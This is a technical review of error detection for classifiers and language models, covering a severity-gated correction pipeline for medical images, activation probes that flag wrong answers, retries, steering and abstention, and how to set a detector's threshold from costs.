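Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates use a second check to limit the harm from false flags. Their system overwrites a flagged prediction only if the error also looks severe, such as confusing a benign skin lesion with a malignant one. In tests, it reduced severe errors by pet, skin-lesion and prostate-tissue classifiers, even though the detector caught only 9% to 39% of the classifiers' errors and a third to a half of its flags were false. On skin lesions, the improvement came entirely from calling fewer benign lesions malignant, and the system missed slightly more malignant lesions than before.

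The paper says the detector learns from the classifier's "latent representations", which usually means hidden-layer activations, but the only inputs the paper describes are the output probabilities. The experiments therefore test a policy of flagging cautiously and overwriting selectively, and are not evidence about reading hidden layers. A hidden-layer detector could replace the one in the paper without changing the other steps.

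### The pipeline

The base classifier is a ResNet-50, and each dataset's classes fall into two superclasses. The pets are 12 breeds of cat and 25 breeds of dog. The skin lesions have four benign diagnoses and three that the paper groups as malignant (melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis). The prostate images show either healthy tissue or cancer of Gleason grade 3, 4 or 5, with higher grades being more severe. An error is mild if it stays within a superclass, such as calling a Persian cat a Siamese, and severe if it crosses to the other, such as calling a Persian cat a beagle.

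After the base classifier makes a prediction, the system takes up to three steps:

1. An error detector reads the class probabilities and estimates whether the prediction is wrong. If it raises no flag, the prediction stands.
2. For a flagged prediction, a severity classifier reads the same probabilities and judges whether the error is mild or severe. If it judges the error mild, the prediction stands.
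3. If it judges the error severe, the system switches to the most probable class in the other superclass.

Suppose the classifier gives a lesion a 40% probability of being a melanoma, 35% an ordinary mole, 20% a benign keratosis and 5% a basal cell carcinoma, so it predicts melanoma. If flagged, this prediction changes to "mole", the second most probable class, only when the severity classifier also labels the error severe. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates leave apparently mild errors alone because the second class might be worse than the first.

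The detector and the severity classifier are both gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees in which each new tree corrects the mistakes of the earlier ones. Together they take 0.1 milliseconds per image, which adds less than 2% to the running time.

### Are the severe errors "non-human"?

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates call mild errors "human-like" and severe ones "non-human", reasoning that a person might confuse two breeds of dog but not a dog and a cat. They concede that people also make some of the severe skin-lesion errors. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, note that one kind of benign keratosis can look like melanoma, so doctors often remove or biopsy it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* includes a study in which board-certified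 dermatologists recognised only about 65% of malignant lesions and 65% of benign ones.

*A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025), an earlier paper that Baeza-Yates co-wrote, defines a human-like error as one that people would also tend to make on the same task. The study therefore had people and two face-recognition systems judge the same pairs of photographs. This definition requires human answers for every kind of image, while the superclass rule requires only the labels.

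Human and machine errors differ. *LAION-C* (2025) measured how much the images that people get wrong overlap with those that vision models get wrong, and found values between 0.15 and 0.45, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap. But a superclass boundary doesn't measure that difference, so "severe" and "mild" are better names for the two kinds of error the pipeline separates.

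The boundary is crude even as a measure of harm. A melanoma labelled as an actinic keratosis counts as a mild error, although Tschandl and colleagues explain that doctors can treat actinic keratoses locally without surgery and that some malignant lesions may need faster treatment than others.

### Results

The researchers trained the pet classifier on 7,393 images from a standard collection and tested it on 18,500 web pictures, 500 per breed. The skin images come from ISIC 2018 and the prostate images from SICAPv2, both public collections. Each cell shows the figure before and after correction.

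| | Pets | Skin lesions | Prostate tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 18,500 | 1,512 | 2,122 |
| Correct predictions | 14,220 → 14,363 | 1,198 → 1,262 | 1,452 → 1,468 |
| Accuracy on exact class | 76.9% → 77.6% | 79.2% → 83.5% | 68.4% → 69.2% |
| Severe errors | 1,843 → 1,702 | 220 → 145 | 191 → 167 |
| Mild errors | 2,437 → 2,435 | 94 → 105 | 479 → 487 |
| Accuracy on superclass | 90.0% → 90.8% | 85.5% → 90.4% | 91.0% → 92.1% |

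Without an oracle, severe errors fell by 34% on skin lesions, 13% on prostate tissue and 8% on pets. Accuracy on the exact class also rose in all three cases.

### Rebuilding the flags

The paper gives the detector's precision and F1 score but not the number of flags. Recall follows from those two figures:

recall = (F1 × precision) / (2 × precision − F1)

The last three columns are calculated from the published scores. Multiplying recall by the number of errors gives the number of errors caught, and dividing that by precision gives the number of flags. Most of the counts are approximate because the published scores are rounded. The paper also tests a baseline that flags any prediction whose softmax confidence is below the average.

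| Images | Detector | Precision | F1 | Recall | Flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | Trees | 62% | 0.39 | 28% | 1,960 | 750 |
| Pets | Confidence | 51% | 0.61 | 76% | 6,370 | 3,120 |
| Skin | Trees | 66% | 0.49 | 39% | 182 | 61 |
| Skin | Confidence | 45% | 0.55 | 72% | 505 | 280 |
| Prostate | Trees | 49% | 0.16 | 9% | 127 | 65 |
| Prostate | Confidence | 48% | 0.51 | 54% | 760 | 395 |

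The paper also reports the detector's accuracy for the trees on skin images (83.20%) and prostate images (68.28%), and both figures exactly match those calculated from the counts in the table.

The prostate detector is very weak. The classifier gets 32% of the prostate images wrong, so random flags would have a precision of 32%. The detector's precision is 49%, and it misses nine in ten errors. The pipeline still removed a net 24 severe errors with only 127 flags, mostly because of the severity classifier.

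### What the severity classifier adds

Switching a mildly wrong prediction to the other superclass does the same harm as switching a correct one, because both create a severe error. So

fall in severe errors = severe errors switched − mild errors switched − correct predictions switched

Switching predictions therefore helps only if more than half of those switched are severe errors. On prostate tissue, barely half of the flagged predictions are errors of any kind, so switching them all would do harm.

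The published scores show roughly how well the severity classifier filters the flags. Its accuracy on skin lesions is 88.43%, which matches 107 out of 121, so it apparently judged the severity of 107 of the 121 caught errors correctly. On prostate tissue, its accuracy of 91.94% matches 57 of the 62 caught errors. The paper also reports its Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, as 0.70 for skin and 0.84 for prostate. In every combination of counts that fits these figures and the fall in severe errors, the system switched at most 14 of the 61 correct skin predictions that the detector had flagged, and at most 14 of the 65 on prostate tissue.

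By the same counts, switching every flagged prediction would have left about 200 to 220 severe errors on skin lesions, hardly better than the original 220 and much worse than the pipeline's 145. Severe errors on prostate tissue would have risen from 191 to more than 230, whereas the pipeline reduced them to 167. On pets, the severity classifier had a coefficient of only 0.26, which probably explains why nearly 2,000 flags added only 143 correct predictions.

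The severity classifier ignores surprisingly many false flags, given that it was trained only on wrong predictions and that a third to a half of the predictions it receives in use are correct. The published totals would also be consistent with a test in which the system corrected only real errors. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates describe no such shortcut and say that the system repairs more errors than it introduces, but they don't report the number of correct predictions it broke, which would settle whether the test used one.

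### Which severe errors disappeared

A severe error on a skin lesion can be a false alarm or a missed malignancy, and the headline figure of 34% includes both. The table shows errors in each direction separately. The figures for cats after correction are inferred from the paper's totals.

| Severe error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign lesion called malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Malignant lesion called benign | 67 | 70 |
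| Healthy prostate tissue called cancer | 55 | 52 |
| Prostate cancer called healthy | 136 | 115 |
| Cat called a dog | 848 | 705 |
| Dog called a cat | 995 | 997 |

After correction, false alarms on skin lesions fell by half and missed malignancies rose by three. That increase could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the pipeline finds more cancers. *Lesion identification and malignancy prediction from clinical dermatological images* reports 1,954 malignant lesions among the 10,015 ISIC training images. At that rate the test set contains about 300 malignant lesions, so the system misses between a fifth and a quarter of them with or without correction.

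The 64 additional correct diagnoses are also all on benign lesions. The number of malignant lesions with the right diagnosis didn't change.

Mild errors on skin lesions rose from 94 to 105, but only among benign lesions, where they went from 64 to 78. Among malignant lesions they fell from 30 to 27. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates welcome the overall rise as a sign that dangerous errors became harmless ones, and their example is a malignant lesion that the pipeline moved from benign to the wrong malignant diagnosis. But the pipeline only ever switches superclass, so a mild error can disappear only by becoming severe. At least three malignant lesions that had the wrong malignant diagnosis must therefore have ended up labelled benign. In the same way, at least 28 dogs labelled with the wrong breed were relabelled as cats.

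The prostate results fit the paper's account better. Missed cancers fell by 21, while correctly graded cancers rose by 13 and cancers given the wrong grade rose by 8. *Self-learning for weakly supervised Gleason grading of local patterns* (2021) lists 1,478 cancerous images in this test set, so the share of missed cancers fell from 9.2% to 7.8%. It also cites only moderate agreement among pathologists about grades, so a wrong grade is an error a human could plausibly make.

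However, the 2,122 images are small patches from 31 slides and 21 patients, according to *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026). Patches from one slide look alike, so the 21 recovered cancers might come from only one or two people.

### What a missed cancer is worth

On skin lesions, the pipeline avoided 78 false alarms but missed three more malignancies. Taking these counts at face value, that is an improvement if a missed malignancy is less than 26 times as bad as a false alarm. Many doctors would put the ratio above 26 for melanoma, though probably not for actinic keratosis.

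In *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026), the same researchers call a malignant lesion labelled benign a "fatal" error and a false alarm merely costly. They retrain the classifier, multiplying the penalty by 20 when it calls a malignant lesion benign and by five when it calls a benign one malignant. On ISIC, the retrained network missed 56 malignant lesions and raised 252 false alarms. A network trained with focal loss, a standard method that concentrates on difficult images, missed 121 and raised 176 false alarms. This is the opposite trade, and it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. The paper's error counts don't agree with its accuracy figures for any size of test set, so the exact ratio is doubtful.

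Retraining also helped more on prostate tissue, where the share of cancers that a ResNet-50 missed fell from 9.1% to 6.2%. But penalties can be too large. With a penalty factor of 20 for misses and no extra penalty for false alarms, the skin classifier missed only 3.6% of malignant lesions, apparently because it called most lesions malignant.

A cheaper way to include costs is conditional risk minimisation, which Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, apply to classifiers with a hierarchy of labels. It needs no detector and no retraining. For each possible answer, it multiplies the cost of giving that answer by the probability of each true class, adds up the results, and picks the cheapest answer:

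expected cost of answer c = Σ_k cost(c, k) × p(class k)

In the earlier example, the malignant classes have a total probability of 45% and the benign ones 55%. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best answer is benign, even though melanoma is the most probable single class. If a miss is ten times as bad, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, calling the lesion benign has an expected loss of 4.5 and calling it malignant 0.55, so the answer stays malignant. This works only if the probabilities are reliable, and networks are often overconfident. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates don't compare their pipeline with this method.

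The paper compares the pipeline with a ResNet-50 trained only to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. This two-class network was right 89.4% of the time, making about 160 severe errors, compared with 220 for the seven-class network and 145 for the pipeline. It therefore achieves most of the reduction without any error detection, though it doesn't identify the type of lesion.

### Limits of the design

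Both the detector and the severity classifier learned from the base classifier's outputs on its own training images, where it makes few errors. The test images were separate, so this doesn't inflate the results, but it probably weakens the detector, since a model trained on few errors will raise few flags. The low recall may be more a side effect of the training data than a deliberate preference for precision. The paper describes no step that sets the detector's threshold, and it lists adaptive thresholds as future work.

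It is unclear whether the skin test images were fully separate from the training images. The paper describes its 1,512 test images as a random 15% of the collection, but 15% of 10,015 is 1,502. Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues (2019), in *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018*, give 1,512 as the size of the official test set. If the researchers used that set, the pipeline's 83.5% accuracy is near the bottom of the range for the top five entries in the 2018 competition, which scored 83% to 90% on the same images. A better base classifier would leave the pipeline fewer errors to correct. If the researchers did split the collection at random, some lesions may appear in both the training and test images, because Tschandl and colleagues included several photographs of the same lesion. The classifier would then look more accurate than it would be on new patients.

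The comparison with softmax confidence is mostly inconclusive because the two detectors flag very different numbers of images. With its threshold at the mean, the softmax baseline flags about a third of all images, while the trees flag 6% to 12%. On pets and skin lesions, the trees have higher precision and the baseline has higher recall, so these results don't show which is better. On prostate tissue, the baseline is clearly better, with almost the same precision as the trees and nearly six times the recall.

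Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also argue that a detector tuned for recall would cause too many false corrections. Their evidence is the confidence baseline's lower precision, but precision reflects false flags, and a false flag can lead to a correction only if the severity classifier also classifies the prediction as severely wrong. They report no results for the full pipeline with the confidence baseline as its detector.

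A rough estimate for skin lesions suggests that the baseline might have done better. It catches about 225 errors, compared with 121 for the trees, and raises 280 false flags, compared with 61. If the severity classifier performed equally well on both sets of flags, the pipeline would remove roughly 100 to 140 severe errors instead of 75. The extra flags may be harder to classify, which would shrink the gain or reverse it. Running the baseline's flags through the existing severity classifier would test this in a few minutes. Without that test, the results support using a cautious detector rather than no correction, but they don't support choosing it over a more sensitive one.

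## Language models asked to revise answers that a probe has flagged

A language model can revise its answer when asked, unlike an image classifier, which gives the same answer each time it runs on the same picture. When a probe flags an answer, the system can ask the model to try again, push its activations away from the error, or withhold the answer. Retrying has helped less than the probes' accuracy would suggest, because models often repeat their mistakes and sometimes change correct answers. Withholding flagged answers has worked more reliably.

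### Reading an answer from the activations

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer produces an activation vector for every token. Researchers often train a probe on the vector for the last token of an answer because that vector reflects all the preceding text. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had nine models solve competition mathematics problems step by step and trained a logistic probe on this vector, similar to the probes on image classifiers.

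For Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, a probe trained on 100 problems reached an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 others. The model's stated confidence was far less informative, with an AUROC of 0.67, because it averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong answers and 4.87 for right ones. For the four other models tested on new problems, the probe's AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.85.

A probe can also read the activations just before the answer appears. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and trained probes on the vector at the equals sign. One probe predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the correct first digit. Both were right about 90% of the time or more, even though the model got many of the selected sums wrong. If the two probes disagree, the answer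 is probably wrong. Most detectors that compared two such probes, or were trained directly on right and wrong answers, were over 90% accurate on a balanced test.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the second probe has more likely learned to refine a partial, noisy result, which the model computes but sometimes fails to output, than to do the addition itself. Their evidence is that probes could decode the numbers being added as early as layer 5, but the sum only in the last layers.

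### What a retry repairs and breaks

Sun and colleagues then used a detector trained on bare sums to check solutions to word problems, in which the model wrote each step as an equation. When the detector flagged a step, they added a sentence such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo that sum. The detector flagged 200 of 685 steps, and 178 of those 200 were wrong. The best wordings fixed 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and changed none of the 22 correct steps that had been flagged. A blunter wording, "That's definitely wrong", fixed 16 steps and made one correct step wrong.

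With a break rate of zero, the break-even precision is also zero, so even a poor detector would help. This matters because the detector's precision would fall from 89% to about a third in normal use. About half the test steps were wrong, whereas the model usually gets 94% of well-formatted steps right. The break rate of zero also comes from only 22 cases. If the true rate were 12%, a test of 22 steps would still show no breaks about one time in 17. At that rate and a precision of one third, the retries would break more steps than they repaired.

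Yuan and colleagues had much less success when they asked models to review whole solutions. Retrying every answer lowered accuracy from 60% to 57% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 70% to 67% for the 7B version. The paper's text attributes this loss to probe-triggered retries, but its results table lists it under "Always retry". Using the probe to choose between the first and second answers left accuracy unchanged for both models. Even a perfect trigger, which retried only the wrong answers, raised accuracy by just one percentage point.

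These figures imply that the 3B model corrected about 2.5% of its wrong answers and changed about 7% of its correct answers to wrong ones. For the corrections to offset the new errors, about 73% of the flagged answers would have to be wrong, and even a perfect probe could gain no more than that one point.

Models can correct far more errors when they have room to reason. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, had models answer multiple-choice questions and then challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The challenge lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 1.3 points when replies were limited to 96 tokens, but raised it by 5.7 points on the same questions when the limit was 1,024. The model had given its first answers without any written reasoning, so the longer reply was its first chance to work through the problem. This probably explains much of the gain, and why Yuan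 and colleagues' models, which had already reasoned step by step, corrected so few errors.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested self-criticism on 1,273 medical questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B corrected 133 wrong answers but made 208 correct answers wrong, which lowered its accuracy from 68.9% to 63.0%.

The table compares these retries. Most of the rates are calculated from the published results, and the last column shows how much accuracy would rise if the model retried only its wrong answers.

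| Retry | Repair rate | Break rate | Break-even precision | Gain with perfect detection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redo one sum (Sun and colleagues) | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0.7 |
| Review a maths solution, 3B model (Yuan and colleagues) | 2.5% | 7% | 73% | 1 |
| Criticise a medical answer (Liu) | 34% | 24% | 41% | 10 |
| Reply in 96 tokens (Lee) | 12% | 8% | 41% | 4 |
| Reply in 1,024 tokens (Lee) | 43% | 14% | 24% | 15 |

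Asking the model to redo a sum is safe but gains little, because the model gets few sums wrong and corrects few of those. Better detection would help most with the medical answers and the longer replies, where the model corrects many errors but also makes many correct answers wrong. None of these models has more than 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may correct more errors.

Liu also trained a probe to predict which medical answers were correct. Of the 30% of answers the probe scored lowest, about 47% were wrong, based on the published accuracies. That is slightly above the break-even precision of 41%, so applying self-criticism to those answers alone should raise accuracy by about one point instead of lowering it by six. Liu did not test this combination, and the estimate assumes that self-criticism is no more likely to make a flagged correct answer wrong than any other correct answer.

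### Flagged correct answers are easier to break

*What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) gives reason to doubt that assumption. Its system interrupts models, mostly Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, as they solve maths problems. At each interruption, the model drafts several questions about its partial solution. A probe reads the activations before and after each question and predicts how often the finished answer would be right. If the lowest prediction is 60% or less, the system sends the most promising question to a "teacher", usually the same model, and the first model uses the reply to rewrite its latest step.

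The researchers sampled several answers per problem with and without the interruptions. The table shows the average change in the share of correct answers, calculated from their results. It separates problems that the model would have got wrong by majority vote from those it would have got right.

| When the system interrupts | Share of interrupted problems that were wrong | Change on wrong ones (points) | Change on right ones (points) | Overall change (points) |
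|---|---|---|---|---|
| At fixed intervals, without the probe | 21% | +6.9 | −2.3 | −0.35 |
| At fixed intervals, if the probe flags | 30% | +7.6 | −5.1 | −1.31 |
| At weak steps, if the probe flags | 51% | +7.4 | −7.4 | +0.22 |

In the last row, a separate model that scores reasoning steps chose which steps to check. Precision rose from 21% to 51%, but the damage to each interrupted correct solution more than tripled, so there was almost no gain. The comparison is rough because the first row covers only one of the three problem collections.

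Luo and colleagues suggest that a question signals doubt and leads the model to reconsider correct reasoning. When the weak-step version interrupted the model on problems it had got right in all five samples, the share of correct answers fell by 13.8 percentage points. The teacher was the same model, so it also had little to add. In one set of 472 replies, about 25% confirmed the reasoning and only 6% corrected it.

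Some of these changes would occur without any interruption. If the model is sampled again, its score can only fall or stay the same on a problem it got right five times out of five, and can only rise or stay the same on one it always got wrong. This effect is larger for problems the model answers inconsistently, which are the ones a good probe selects.

### Steering away from the error

Another approach is to change the activations while the model writes, which researchers call steering. A probe's weight vector, w, points in the direction that raises the predicted chance of an error, so an obvious idea is to remove that direction from the activation vector h:

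h′ = h − α (h · ŵ) ŵ

Here ŵ is w scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. Yuan and colleagues gained at most three points with the 3B model and four with the 7B model. The strongest setting lowered the 3B model's score by six points. If they tested this on their usual 200 problems, gains that small could easily be chance.

Liu tried 29 versions of steering on the medical questions and found no reliable improvement. In three versions that Liu examined closely, steering changed between 38% and 56% of answers, but about as many became wrong as became right, or more. A small trained network that adjusted the activations differently for each input did better. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 right answers wrong, raising accuracy by 2.8 points.

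One problem is that the best direction for detecting something is often a poor direction for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions given by

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of two classes, such as true and false answers, Σ is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to Fisher's discriminant, which avoids directions where each class varies a lot. A large λ gives nearly the straight line between the two averages. In all three models, detection worked best at a fairly small λ and steering worked best closer to the straight line. For truthfulness, the best detecting direction changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the straight line did, with the same side effects on unrelated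 text.

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, focus on when and how strongly to steer. Their method, Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA), trains a linear probe to estimate the model's error as w · h. If the estimate is above a threshold α, MERA makes the smallest change to the activations that lowers it to α:

change in h = [(α − w · h) / ‖w‖²] w

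If the estimate is already low enough, MERA does nothing. "Abstention" here means leaving the activations alone, not withholding an answer.

To choose α, MERA tries ten values on labelled examples and measures how each changes accuracy. It steers only if the best gain exceeds a margin for chance, √[ln(2K/δ) / (2N)], where K is the number of values tried, N is the number of examples and δ is the accepted risk of a false success. With ten values, 1,000 examples and a 1% risk, the gain must exceed 6.2 percentage points.

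Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on six small models and five tasks, reading the answer in two ways, for 60 results in total. Accuracy rose in 24, stayed the same in 34 and fell very slightly in two. The largest improvement removed 87% of the errors in a spam-detection task. On two sets of harder exam questions, only three of 24 results improved. Steering along the weights of a logistic probe without calibration was much riskier and reduced accuracy to zero in several cases. MERA's main advantage is that it usually avoids reducing accuracy, though it needs labelled examples from each task.

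Cheng et al. (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, also steer only when they detect a problem, but first go back and rewrite the tokens where the text went off course. They report better results than the comparison methods on seven question sets.

Better detection would make some forms of steering much more effective. Lee steered models towards keeping their first answer under challenge, but only when a detector predicted that it was right. The detectors had an AUROC of up to 0.81, yet accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B, compared with 6.9 points when an oracle decided which answers to protect.

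### Wrong answers or hard questions?

Models make more mistakes on hard questions, so a probe might find errors just by recognising those questions. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, and half the questions are hard. A probe that recognises hard questions and ignores the answers would have an AUROC of 0.81. But it could only guess when comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

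Comparing answers to the same question is therefore a better test. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) does this with Ouro-RLTT, a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. The model solved logic puzzles that asked whether a statement followed from some facts and rules. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, only in answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point.

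On the first set of puzzles, the probe predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used the model's token probabilities. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and added simple facts about each question to the baseline, such as its length and the number of reasoning steps needed. On these puzzles, the baseline scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

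Difficulty did not fully explain the results, however. Kirin took 73 pairs of answers from the second set, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question. The probe gave the right answer the better score in 74% of pairs (95% confidence interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline.

The hidden layers may not have been necessary, since a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right in 76% of those where the wrong answer would state its conclusion first, but in only 52% of the others, which is hardly better than guessing. It may mostly have detected solutions that were moving quickly to a conclusion. On grade-school maths problems, the probe was right in 53% of pairs, and on another version of the model it was right in 57%. Both results are compatible with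 guessing.

Yuan and colleagues also compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's average scores for the two groups differed by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below the 0.95 across different problems. The same calculation gives only 0.54 for the 14B model. When the 3B model wrote 12 solutions per problem, the solution the probe scored highest was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. If the probe could distinguish right from wrong solutions to the same problem with an AUROC of 0.95, it should have done much better, so most of its success across problems probably came from separating hard problems from easy ones.

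Liu tried to rule out difficulty as the explanation by training a probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. This probe looked for questions that the model usually gets right but got wrong this time. It was 54% accurate, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 62% for a probe at the end of the answer when both classes count equally. But how often a model gets a question right is a measure of difficulty, so the result suggests that difficulty becomes easier to read once the model starts reasoning, not that the probe detects something else.

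If a probe mostly detects hard questions, that would explain why retries help less than hoped. The model is then retrying problems it tends to fail, and the correct answers that the probe flags are often ones the model reaches only some of the time.

### Withholding the answer

Question difficulty is less of a problem when the system withholds flagged answers, because withholding answers to hard questions still makes the remaining answers more accurate. When the 40% of medical answers that Liu's probe scored lowest were withheld, accuracy on the rest rose from about 67% to 72%. In Kirin's experiment, accuracy rose to 92.6% on the 70% of answers scored highest by a probe that read the full reasoning, compared with 88.4% when answers were selected by length and token probabilities. However, once the model had finished four answers to each question, adding Kirin's early probe did not improve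 on a baseline that included agreement among those answers.

Steering also works better for abstention than for correction. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. Shifting the activations from high to low confidence raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 7.0% to 66.5%.

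Sadeghi and Becker tested whether a probe makes this kind of steering more selective. They gave three models 4,000 factual questions and steered them towards answering "unknown", either on every question or only on those that the probe flagged. The table shows the increase in withheld answers, in percentage points. An "uncertain error" is a wrong answer for which the model gave no correct answer in five further samples and repeated the original answer at most twice.

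| Model | Uncertain errors, all steered | Uncertain errors, only flagged steered | Correct answers, all steered | Correct answers, only flagged steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44 | 29 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 25 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 17 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The researchers had decided in advance that the probe would succeed if it kept at least 80% of the benefit on uncertain errors and at least halved the loss of correct answers. It met both criteria only in Qwen. In Gemma, steering every question lost just five of 644 correct answers, so the probe had little room to reduce the loss.

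For a fairer comparison, the researchers weakened the steering until both methods withheld the same number of correct answers. The probe then withheld more uncertain errors in all three models (29% against 25% in LLaMA, 25% against 12% in Qwen and 17% against 15% in Gemma). Neither method helped much with confident errors, which the models repeated in at least four of five samples. Even steering every question made the models withhold only 2 to 5% more of these errors.

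Sadeghi and Becker also replaced the probe with the entropy of the model's first answer token, a measure of uncertainty that needs only the output probabilities. The entropy method passed their test in LLaMA but failed in the other two models, so neither method of choosing which questions to steer was consistently better.

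## Setting the threshold: when to favour precision and when recall

A detector's threshold should depend on what happens to the flagged predictions. If the system replaces them automatically and the replacements are often wrong, the detector should flag only near-certain errors. If a person can check them with little effort, the detector should also flag many predictions that are probably right. An operator who knows the repair rate, the break rate and the costs can calculate the threshold with a short formula. Some methods instead set the threshold to meet a guarantee, such as catching 95% of errors, but they don't determine whether meeting that target is worth the costs.

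### From costs to a threshold

An operator can set the threshold in four steps.

1. Choose what to do with a flagged prediction: overwrite it, withhold it or send it to a person.
2. Try that action on held-out predictions, both right and wrong, to measure the repair rate *r* and the break rate *b*. Decide what a repair is worth (G), what a break costs (L) and what handling a flag costs (h).
3. Convert the detector's score for each prediction into a probability *q* that the prediction is wrong.
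4. Flag the prediction only if the expected gain is positive, which means that *q* has to exceed the break-even value from earlier:

q > (b × L + h) / (r × G + b × L)

The formula now uses each prediction's error probability instead of the precision of all the flags together. Ferrer (2022) explains in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* that choosing the action with the lowest expected cost for each case in this way, known as a Bayes decision, minimises the average cost if the probabilities are accurate.

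Step 2 needs a fair number of labelled errors. If a replacement repairs 34% of 50 caught errors, the true repair rate could easily be anywhere from 21% to 47%. With a break rate of 100%, and if new errors are as harmful as the ones repaired, the right threshold would then lie between 68% and 83%. The repair rate may also vary with the score, as Ishimoto and colleagues found that confident errors were harder to repair. An operator with enough data should therefore measure both rates on predictions near the likely threshold.

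In step 3, the usual method is to fit a logistic regression on held-out predictions, with the detector's score as its only input. These predictions should include errors at the classifier's real rate. If the builders balanced right and wrong predictions, as Gorbett and Blanchard did, the probabilities come out far too high, and the operator has to correct the odds using the base error rate *e*:

real odds = odds on balanced data × e / (1 − e)

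An error probability of 75% on balanced data means odds of 3 to 1. If the classifier is wrong only 5% of the time, the odds of an error are about 0.16 to 1, or a probability of 14%.

The operator can also skip the probabilities, calculate the total gain at every threshold on held-out data, and choose the threshold with the highest gain. This works even if the scores are badly calibrated. If the held-out data contain few errors, though, that threshold may have come out best by chance, so the operator should measure its gain again on fresh data.

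### One detector, two thresholds

Suppose a detector sorts 10,000 predictions, 800 of them wrong, into six groups by error probability. The operator is considering two actions.

The first is to overwrite flagged predictions. Xiao and colleagues' results for SelfChecker's replacements with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 imply a repair rate of 34% and a break rate of 100%. If a repair does as much good as a break does harm, the threshold is 1/1.34, or about 75%.

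The second is to send flagged predictions to a reviewer who is always right. Each review costs 1 unit and each missed error costs 20, so the threshold is a 1/20, or 5%, probability of error. The last two columns of the table show what acting on each group would add.

| Error probability | Predictions | Wrong | Overwriting: change in correct predictions | Review: net gain in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
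| 90% | 200 | 180 | +41 | +3,400 |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | +14 | +3,000 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | −39 | +2,200 |
| 30% | 400 | 120 | −239 | +2,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | −866 | +1,000 |
| 1.5% | 8,000 | 120 | −7,839 | −5,600 |

For overwriting, the detector should flag only the top two groups, which gives 400 flags with a precision of 85% and a recall of 42.5%. For review, it should flag the top five groups, which gives 2,000 flags with a precision of 34% and a recall of 85%.

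The same detector can be set to favour precision or recall, and the better setting depends on how its flags are used. Precision matters most when a false flag does damage and acting on a correct flag often fails to fix the error. When acting on a flag is easy and safe, and a missed error does serious harm, recall matters most. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates favour precision for a pipeline that overwrites diagnoses, but their reasoning would not apply to a clinic where doctors check every flag.

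### The last flag has to break even

If the operator also overwrites the third group, precision over all 600 flags is 77%, still above the break-even 75%, and the system gets 16 more predictions right than it would with no overwriting. Overwriting only the top two groups would increase that gain to 56. Overwriting the third group reduces the number of correct predictions by 39, but the overall precision doesn't reveal this because more of the flags in the top two groups are correct.

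Reviewing all 10,000 predictions also has a precision above break-even, at 8% against 5%, and a net gain of 6,000 units, but stopping after the top five groups gains 11,600. An average precision above break-even therefore shows only that acting on the flags is better than ignoring them. To check the threshold, the operator has to look at the flags just above it, which should be barely worth acting on.

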